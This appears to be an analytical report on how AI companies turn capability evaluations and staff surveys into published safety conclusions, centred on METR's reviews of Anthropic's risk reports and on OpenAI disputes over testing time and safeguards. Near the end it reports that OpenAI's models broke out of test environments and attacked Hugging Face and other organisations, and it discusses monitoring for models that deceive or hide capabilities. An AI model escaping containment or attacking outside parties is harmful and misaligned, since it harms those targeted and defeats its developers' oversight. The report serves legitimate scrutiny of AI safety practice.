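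A company can reduce C by preparing before it has a worrying result. If its safeguards are ready to use, it can justify acting on weaker evidence. Anthropic had begun work on the ASL-3 protections before it tested Claude Opus 4. Before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cyber security.

### Do strong scores show that a model is safe?

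Outsiders have less reason to question a company that adds safeguards than one that clears a high-scoring model. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, argued that the companies seldom explain why such scores indicate safety. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on most of its biology tests, but concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of the High threshold. It did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what score would have changed it.

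Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4 and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so a weaker model could still be above the threshold.

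He also argued that poor elicitation made the scores too low. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The number missing from the decision rule is how often a model that has the capability would still get a reassuring result, which was 30% in the invented example. Without an estimate of this, a reader cannot tell whether a negative result leaves a 3% or a 0.3% chance that the model has the capability.

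The companies have some grounds for secrecy. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks that worried it most, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them, and OpenAI's internal reports contain material that it does not publish. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a laboratory protocol or an exploit, but a weaker reason to withhold a pass mark, which would help an attacker very little.

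OpenAI answers more of the criticism in its account of GPT-5.3-Codex, which explains what each cyber test measures and where it falls short. However, the account does not fully explain why the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* states this result without qualification, and OpenAI later attributed it to a lack of consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI linked to consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three successes out of 102. The gap was wider on the simulated networks, and OpenAI may have given those results more weight. If the decision did depend on CVE-Bench, OpenAI moved from "does not reach High" to "cannot rule out High" because of a difference that could easily be due to chance.

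Claims about safeguards can be hard to check too, and a precautionary classification is worth little if the precautions are uncertain. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that product's system card, criticises OpenAI's standard for protecting models classified as High from theft as so vague that nobody outside the company could prove it had failed to meet it.

### Can a company change the threshold as it gets close?

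Critics also accuse companies of reinterpreting their thresholds when a model approaches them. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, although the company said the model did not need ASL-4 protections. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic made that revision seven months before the release, not at the last moment, but it still removed a promise meant to reassure people about future models.

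Anthropic also reworded its thresholds in 2026. Thezvi notes that the threshold for new biological weapons now covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human expertise, which leaves out other ways a model could help. He expects companies to revise or sidestep a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the model is plainly dangerous but technically below. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly sensible release decisions so far.

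Some of the ambiguity was in the definitions from the start. OpenAI's post about its planning described High capability in cyber security as the ability to develop new remote attacks on well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex defines the same level by whether a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating them. A model that helps skilled intruders but cannot work alone would meet the first description and might not meet the second. OpenAI may have meant the two to be equivalent, but staff applying them to a borderline model could disagree in good faith.

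The defence from inside Anthropic is that the people who designed the thresholds expected a clear line, but real results were much more ambiguous. One of the staff who worked on version 3 of its policy, giving his own views, wrote that more than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, and despite considerable effort that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence either that the risk was high or that it was low.

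He also argued that the old thresholds distorted safety work. He understood the next levels to require protection against government-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those levels within two years. He didn't see how the company could build such protection in time without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. He thought these requirements were making the company worse at assessing risk and planning realistic improvements. He credited the policy with helping at ASL-3, where the target was difficult but achievable, and thought that without it Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse.

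This part of the defence is persuasive because the decision rule works only if staff estimate p without regard to C. When a finding automatically triggers a very expensive response, everyone who would have to pay for it has a reason to doubt the finding. Research on software projects has found that people are similarly reluctant to report problems that would reflect badly on them.

In Version 3, Anthropic dealt with the pressure by dropping its commitment to delay development until safeguards were ready. Critics took this as proof that the commitment had never been real, because the company could rewrite it when it became hard to keep. Anthropic could have kept more of the old policy by having people with no stake in the release estimate p. It could also have set different responses for different probabilities, such as extra monitoring at 5% and a delay at 50%. Staff would then have had less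 reason to argue that a doubtful model was safe, because a modest doubt would have led only to a modest response, such as extra monitoring.

Companies need some freedom to relax their rules, as Thezvi accepts, because a company that could never loosen a rule would never adopt a strict one. But he wants relaxing them to be much harder when a model is about to cross a threshold. A fixed delay before any relaxed rule takes effect would help. The company could still correct a badly designed threshold, but it would have to apply the old one to the model that prompted the change.

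## How do staff judgements become the company's published conclusion?

When a model has saturated the tests, a developer may have to rely on its own staff's judgement of what the model can do. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This is the best-documented case of staff opinions becoming a company's published conclusion, because METR later examined the staff survey behind it and published its objections.

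The conclusion appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rated four risks. It rated automated research and development (R&D) "very low", with no qualification. It rated sabotage by its models and known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and new kinds of weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A reader would reasonably have concluded that automated R&D worried Anthropic least.

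### The survey of 16 employees

In its system card for Opus 4.6, quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

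Eleven people chose that answer. Anthropic sent the other five direct messages about their replies and concluded that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of the five ended up below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic also warned that such assessments would become much more ambiguous in future.

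In the risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no.

Anthropic had good reason to follow up, because an employee who misreads a question gives a misleading answer. The company had also disclosed the five original answers in its system card. But the sentence in the risk report does not indicate that anyone first answered differently.

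### METR's objections

METR graded its objections by how seriously they threatened the report's conclusion. It rated none as critical but several as significant, meaning that they left real uncertainty about part of the argument.

One of these was about the answer options. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. If a company's threshold for action were 5%, only the second estimate would justify acting immediately. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

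METR also doubted that employees could answer the question accurately. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed the most it could do with better elicitation. The system card gives this view some support. According to lifearchitect, estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Part of the spread may be real because people do different jobs, but the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

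Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically without doing all of it, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for doing so.

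METR rated its complaints about the survey's wording as minor. The title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and the opening line stated that employees' answers would help rule that level in or out. The table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might nudge people towards lower answers. It also thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had received only summaries of the exchanges.

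The choice of whom to contact may have mattered more than the tone of the messages. Anthropic checked only the answers that implied a higher risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If one of the other eleven respondents had also misread the question and really thought the chance was above 50%, that answer would have gone uncorrected. Anthropic could have avoided this bias with little extra work by checking all 16 answers, or a few chosen at random.

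METR also treated the small sample as a minor problem. A larger sample would not have fixed the worst defect, because even if a hundred employees had answered the same question, we still would not know whether they meant 1% or 45%.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it thought the report's evidence was not enough to establish this, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. METR relied mainly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also sent METR unpublished information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which suggested a lower risk.

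Nobody at Anthropic could have known in February that months of public use would pass without such reports. The company's leaders may have had better evidence than they published, since METR found the unpublished information useful, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company. An organisation would learn nothing from this case if it judged its process by whether the conclusion proved correct.

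On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood, and the second left out two objections that METR expected Anthropic's revisions to resolve. METR expected the revised report to make clear that one employee had never directly answered the survey question, and to describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", because without that word the survey appeared to rule out more than it had covered. METR published both versions and recommended reading the original. The expected changes corrected the description of the survey and did not alter the "very low" rating.

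### One survey, five summaries

The table gives five summaries of the survey. The first closely follows Anthropic's published sentence, and the second follows METR's preferred wording. The other three are also defensible readings of the same replies.

| Summary | What a reader would not learn |
|---|---|
| "None of the 16 believed that the model met the threshold." | One never directly answered, and the others could have put the chance as high as 49% |
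| "After follow-up, 15 put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer." | How far below 50% they put it |
| "Eleven of 16 put the chance below 50% without any follow-up." | Four of the other five later did the same |
| "Nearly a third of those surveyed did not at first call it unlikely." | Some of them had a different threshold in mind |
| "The survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance." | Fifteen of the 16 settled on an answer below 50% |

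"Nearly a third" would make the most alarming headline, but it is unfair to Anthropic because it counts misunderstandings as considered opinions. It is also imprecise, since with five people out of 16, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 14% to 56%, even if the 16 were a random sample of the staff. "None of the 16" is too favourable to Anthropic. Whether someone "believed" that the model met the threshold is also the wrong thing to report to a leader who might want to act on a 10% chance.

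A fair summary needs three sentences: "After we contacted five people about their first answers, 15 of 16 put the chance below 50%. One did not directly answer. We did not ask how far below 50% the chance was." A writer is most likely to cut the last sentence, because it reveals a flaw in the survey.

The risk report's wording also became firmer between the detailed section and the executive summary. In the section on automated R&D, as METR quotes it, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to) the point" of fully automating the work. In the summary, Anthropic described the model as "far from being able to" do so. This is a stronger claim, because a model can be not very close to a threshold without being far from it. An executive who read only the summary would have received a claim the section did not fully support, and would not have learned that it depended on a survey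 question whose lowest answer was "<50%". Anthropic may have believed the stronger version, and it had some evidence besides the survey. But the change is an example, within one document, of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

### The August report and METR's reply

By August the argument had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. Anthropic had updated its threshold since the February report, and the July policy set it at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the doubling is relative to the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Whatever prompted the change, it dealt with METR's objection that AI can accelerate research without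 fully automating it.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises what Anthropic reported in August. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems. AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed.

METR responded on 5 November with a review of the report's section on automated R&D and a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The judgements that followed the August report are easy to confuse because they refer to different dates.

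| Who made the judgement | What they concluded | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Research is significantly faster with AI, but not twice as fast | Models as of 15 July |
| METR, review of 5 November | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold | Models as of 15 July |
| METR, acceleration study of 5 November | Capabilities are improving about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times | October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
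| Cotra, 6 November | Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already | Her reading of METR's study |
| Anthropic, investor filing of 10 November | It has met the threshold | Its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the danger but doubted its judgement about whether it had reached the threshold. These positions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it while the risk is still low. A press officer could therefore truthfully say that METR agreed with Anthropic, and a critic could cite METR's view that the company might have reached the threshold without recognising it.

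METR also had later data than the August report used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August and September, and a third in September and October. METR worked with the company's data until 29 October. A change in a line's slope is much easier to see with more points after it, so METR's doubts do not show that Anthropic's staff misread the evidence available to them in July.

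### How likely is "plausible"?

METR did not attach a probability to the word "plausible", which does not appear in the American intelligence agencies' table of terms, but its study contains enough for a rough calculation. thezvi quotes METR's main statistical result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

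If errors in that estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. An intelligence analyst would have to call a 40% chance "unlikely". "It is unlikely that progress has doubled" and "it is plausible that progress has doubled" could therefore describe the same result, and a leader who heard only one of them would probably react differently depending on which it was.

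The 40% covers only statistical error in one index, for the year to October. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times is a judgement that allows for other problems. METR gave two reasons why it might have overstated the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The acceleration may not extend from well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade, to messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been faster than the data suggest, which would mean it has sped up less. This second problem could easily determine the conclusion, because if the true earlier rate was 20% higher than METR estimated, the acceleration would be about 1.6 times rather than 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's figure could also prove too low if automating more of the research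 speeds up progress further.

Anthropic had published lower figures in the preceding weeks. thezvi cites the Claude Opus 5.5 system card's estimate of at least 1.5 times, and Infobae cites the Haiku 5.5 card's estimate of 1.7 times. METR attributed its higher number to data from newer, unreleased models. Apart from the August report, most of the published estimates were close to each other, and the dispute was largely about whether they were above or below a threshold.

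Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions "some internal disagreements and uncertainty" among METR's researchers, who still concluded that the rate had doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, stressed that she was giving her own opinion. Her opinion was firmer than METR's official one, but she was judging the position in the autumn, whereas METR was judging the models of July. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes the finding somewhat more credible, because the researchers were not confirming what they already believed.

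### Three things that can double

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "twice as fast", which can describe an employee's output, the pace of research, or the rate at which models improve. As Cotra describes it, the threshold refers only to the last of these, which is the hardest to double.

She starts from the fact that a model's capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not accelerated. Better algorithms must therefore account for all of the acceleration, which means the rate of algorithmic progress must more than double, to perhaps 2.5 to 3 times the old rate. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

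Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, and computing power grows as before, making labour k times more productive speeds up algorithmic progress by only the square root of k:

speed-up in algorithmic progress = √k

Labour must therefore become 4 to 9 times as productive to reach a speed-up of 2 to 3. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps 10, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research moves faster. By the same formula, if a company's researchers doubled their output, its algorithmic progress would speed up by about 40%.

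The median staff estimate for Opus 4.6 was a 100% increase in productivity, which would fall well short of doubling progress. By October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Cotra notes that this closely matches her figure of 10, but the match should not count for much. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

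Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga reports it, compared the speed of research with and without AI. METR's headline figure compared how quickly models improve now with how quickly they improved in an earlier period. These are not quite the same measure, so the change from "not yet twice as fast" in August to "about twice as fast" in November doesn't show that one of them was wrong or that a great deal happened in between, though a leader might read it that way.

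### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. The investor filing came five days later.

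McCandlish did not dispute that the models might already have crossed the threshold in July, and he did not defend the wording of the August report. His cautious reply was more useful than a rebuttal would have been, but outsiders still had no explanation of how the company had weighed the evidence in August.

### How much can outsiders check?

METR's access and Anthropic's control over METR's text changed considerably between the reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of a third review, on whether models might act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings.

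| METR's work | What METR used | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of automated R&D in the February report | Public evidence, an unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Redaction and a veto | Nothing |
| Review of misalignment in the August report, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Redaction and a veto | Nothing |
| Study of acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

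A veto is a serious restriction because a company could use it to suppress a hostile review. Anthropic did not use its veto, and it let METR say publicly throughout the first review that the work was under way, so people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared. METR still published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. However, a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism before anyone asks, and readers cannot detect that. METR described the arrangement as part of a pilot and wanted companies in future reviews to have only the right to redact.

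For the November study, METR saw far more, including scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and past data on the efficiency of the company's algorithms. thezvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages of text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing.

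As a result, METR could check Anthropic much more thoroughly in November than in April, but METR's own conclusions became much harder for the public to check. For example, METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but Rodriguez notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number, and that METR admitted people would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Outsiders who repeated the analysis might not even find the acceleration. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump, and the case for a lasting acceleration depends on internal models that outsiders cannot test.

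METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. A reader who could see it might therefore become less confident in METR's case, although thezvi assumes the hidden evidence would make the case stronger.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is a good one for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding how much weight METR gave to each kind of evidence, because knowing that would help a rival very little.

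Redaction leaves readers little to judge by except METR's reputation. Scripps News reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and tokens (credit for using their models), which it needs for its research. A harsh review could put that access at risk. METR was willing to criticise the February survey, which is some evidence that this risk has not stopped it from speaking critically.

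Legislators could examine the evidence in confidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. thezvi argues that the US Congress should want to see the full report, and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A UK committee requested the unredacted text on 27 November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of the August report when thezvi was writing.

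OpenAI also piloted a review in which a 61-page internal report became a broad public summary. Such a summary hides more than a redacted report does, because redaction marks show readers where something is missing.

### Publishing the internal review

Anthropic had published more of its internal disagreement in 2025. In a pilot risk report on sabotage by its models, it concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and it published two reviews alongside the report. One was internal, and the other was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts for its review.

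An internal review can include things an outsider would miss, because its writers know which tests went badly and which arguments colleagues found unconvincing. Its writers also depend on the company for their jobs, so readers need an external review as well. Anthropic again had an internal review of the automated R&D section in its February 2026 report, but METR lists that review among the unpublished documents it received. Readers therefore could not compare the "very low" rating with the opinion of the staff Anthropic had asked to check it.

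## When have AI company leaders followed or rejected staff advice?

Several times since 2023, staff at AI companies have reportedly asked for more testing or stronger safeguards and not received them. At least once, leaders held a model back after researchers raised concerns. But none of the cases below clearly shows leaders overruling the people who ran the tests on how confidently to state a dangerous-capability finding. Most were disputes about how thoroughly to test a model, how to control it, or whether to release it.

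| What was in dispute | Case | What leaders did | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a test showed | Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold | Company documents and METR's review |
| Whether a model needed a safety review | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Allegedly claimed that lawyers had waived the review | A named witness under oath, and a screenshot described in the press |
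| Whether testing was long enough | GPT-4o, 2024 | Kept the launch date and agreed a fallback plan | Anonymous staff on both sides, and a named spokesperson |
| Whether testing was long enough | o3, 2025 | Reportedly gave testers less than a week | Anonymous testers |
| Which safeguards were needed | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Rejected the critics' reading of the safety framework | Outside experts, and the company's reply |
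| Which safeguards were needed | Monitoring of models during tests, 2026 | Put the release schedule first | Emails seen by reporters, and anonymous employees |
| Whether to release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held the model back | A named official |
| Whether to release | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | Had not released them | More than two dozen anonymous sources |

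We cannot estimate from these cases how often leaders reject advice, because staff have most reason to call a reporter when leaders have overruled them, companies have most reason to publicise cases in which they listened, and routine agreement seldom makes the news. Most of the cases concern OpenAI. That may reflect how its leaders behave, but also how closely the press follows the company and how willing its staff are to talk. Staff may become less willing after OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, one of the events that prompted *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Google DeepMind's absence from the table is not evidence that its leaders listen more.

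### Why disputes about confidence stay hidden

Anthropic's employee survey is the closest case to a dispute about what a test showed. The company's published sentence was firmer than the employees' first answers, but nobody has shown that leaders overruled any of the employees.

To show that leaders changed how confidently a finding was stated, an outsider would need the testers' original wording, the wording leaders approved, and some sign that the testers objected. Companies usually publish only the approved wording. A tester who sees "we cannot rule this out" become "we consider this unlikely" may also regard the change as editing, and is less likely to risk their job over it than over a cancelled test. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such changes are rare.

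### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a safety review?

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new versions of OpenAI's models. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal investigated a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, needed the board's review. According to thezvi's summary of her account, in *OpenAI #12*, Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need it. The head lawyer denied having said so. Windows Central, which also draws on the Journal, reports that Altman's claim appeared in a screenshot purportedly from Murati's Slack channel.

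Murati later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Dupré does not name the model, but the details match Hagey's account of GPT-4 Turbo.

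The claim about GPT-4 Turbo also seems to have been part of the case for removing Altman as chief executive in November 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then on its board, testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo containing screenshots. In Hagey's account, he had collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty, including the one about GPT-4 Turbo.

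There is less independent evidence than the number of documents suggests. The screenshots came largely from Murati, and thezvi infers that she was also a key source for Hagey's article, so the memo, the article and the testimony may all depend mainly on her. She now runs a competing AI company, but she was testifying under threat of perjury, and the lawyer's reported denial supports her. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's argument that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company. That may be true, but it would not disprove the claim about the safety board.

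If Murati is right, Altman misreported legal advice about whether a review was necessary. That is serious, but it is not a dispute about test results. Nor does it show that the model skipped review, since Murati's testimony, as Dupré reports it, concerns only what Altman told her. thezvi assumes that the model did skip review and calls that decision "not crazy" in itself. He criticises only the false statement.

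Hagey also reported earlier problems with the same board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. thezvi adds that Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors.

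In both stories about approvals, a senior person passed on a conclusion ("the lawyers agree", "the board approved it") that the recipient could check only by going back to its source. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes Murati's wider complaint that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". A company could remove much of the problem with little effort by requiring any waiver of a safety review to come in writing from whoever granted it.

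### Testing GPT-4o in one week

The May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, a model that could respond to speech and images, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and testers compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

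A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, defended the testing of GPT-4o. He acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. In April he had discussed the problem with company leaders, including Murati, and they had agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. He conceded that this was "not the best way to do it".

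OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI separately reported that more than 70 external experts had helped assess the risks of GPT-4o. Their help does not settle the complaint, which was about the framework's tests in the final week.

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that the tests took a week and that the schedule was tight, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. Employees had expected the model to pass. At least one member of the testing team thought a week was enough, so leaders did not simply reject the testers' advice. The critics did not claim that GPT-4o had crossed a threshold or that anyone had altered a result.

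The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it gave leaders something to launch if the news was bad, so they had less to lose by accepting it. But it could help only if a week of testing was likely to reveal a danger. Testers of the earlier GPT-4 had six months and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025). A team that already knows where to look can work faster, but it may still miss abilities that take two months of exploration to find. The Safety Advisory Group, which had to interpret the results, was also short of time.

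OpenAI appears to have hurried for commercial reasons. Fortune (2024) cites people familiar with the company who described relentless pressure to introduce products such as GPT-4o. It also reports that OpenAI timed its demonstration to upstage Google, which was due to present new features for its own chatbot later that week.

Held had said that OpenAI would allow more time in future, but in April 2025 testers made the same complaint about o3. TechBriefly reports that they had less than a week and quotes one as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Windows Central quotes an anonymous source who called the approach "reckless". These accounts are less balanced than those about GPT-4o, because no tester defends the schedule. But the complaint matters more for o3, since OpenAI itself put that model close to the High threshold in biology. A short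 test is much less likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold when the model is close to it than when everyone expects it to fall far below.

### Disputes over safeguards

When OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber security in February 2026, outside safety experts claimed that the company had failed to add protections its own framework required. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its capabilities or otherwise works against the developer's intentions when the company uses it widely in its own systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed whether the framework required them in this case, and that experts raised the question again in July.

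The case shows that a company and its critics can accept the same classification but disagree about what it requires. If OpenAI could classify a model as High and then interpret the resulting duties narrowly, the precaution would be weaker than the word "High" suggests. The critics were outsiders, so the case does not show that leaders overruled their own staff.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while it tested them, according to a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 29 September 2026). The reporters saw the messages. According to the full text, reprinted by DT Next, executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI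 added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

This is the best-documented public case of leaders rejecting a safety concern at OpenAI, because the reporters saw the warnings in writing. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, since the executives did reply. According to the employees, the executives heard the concern but overrode it because they decided the schedule mattered more.

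The emails are not public, and the claim that nothing changed comes from the anonymous employees. We also do not know whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack, so the attack does not prove that they had judged the risk correctly. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to be careful about the newspaper's choice of stories, but little reason to doubt that the messages exist.

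Two members of staff said that other employees had raised similar concerns for months, and that OpenAI dismissed each one or acted too slowly. Security researchers outside the company described a similar reception. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with the help of an Anthropic model. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

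OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had fixed the flaws that outside researchers found. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. In the reply that the Times printed, he did not deny that the email exchange had taken place.

The employees' warning was about how OpenAI ran its tests, but the framework's procedures mostly cover what to do with the results. OpenAI has committed to recording how the Safety Advisory Group handles test results, but not how executives handle concerns emailed to them. A concern about monitoring may therefore reach senior leaders quickly without leaving a record for the board's safety committee, even though poor monitoring can be as dangerous as a misread score.

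### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

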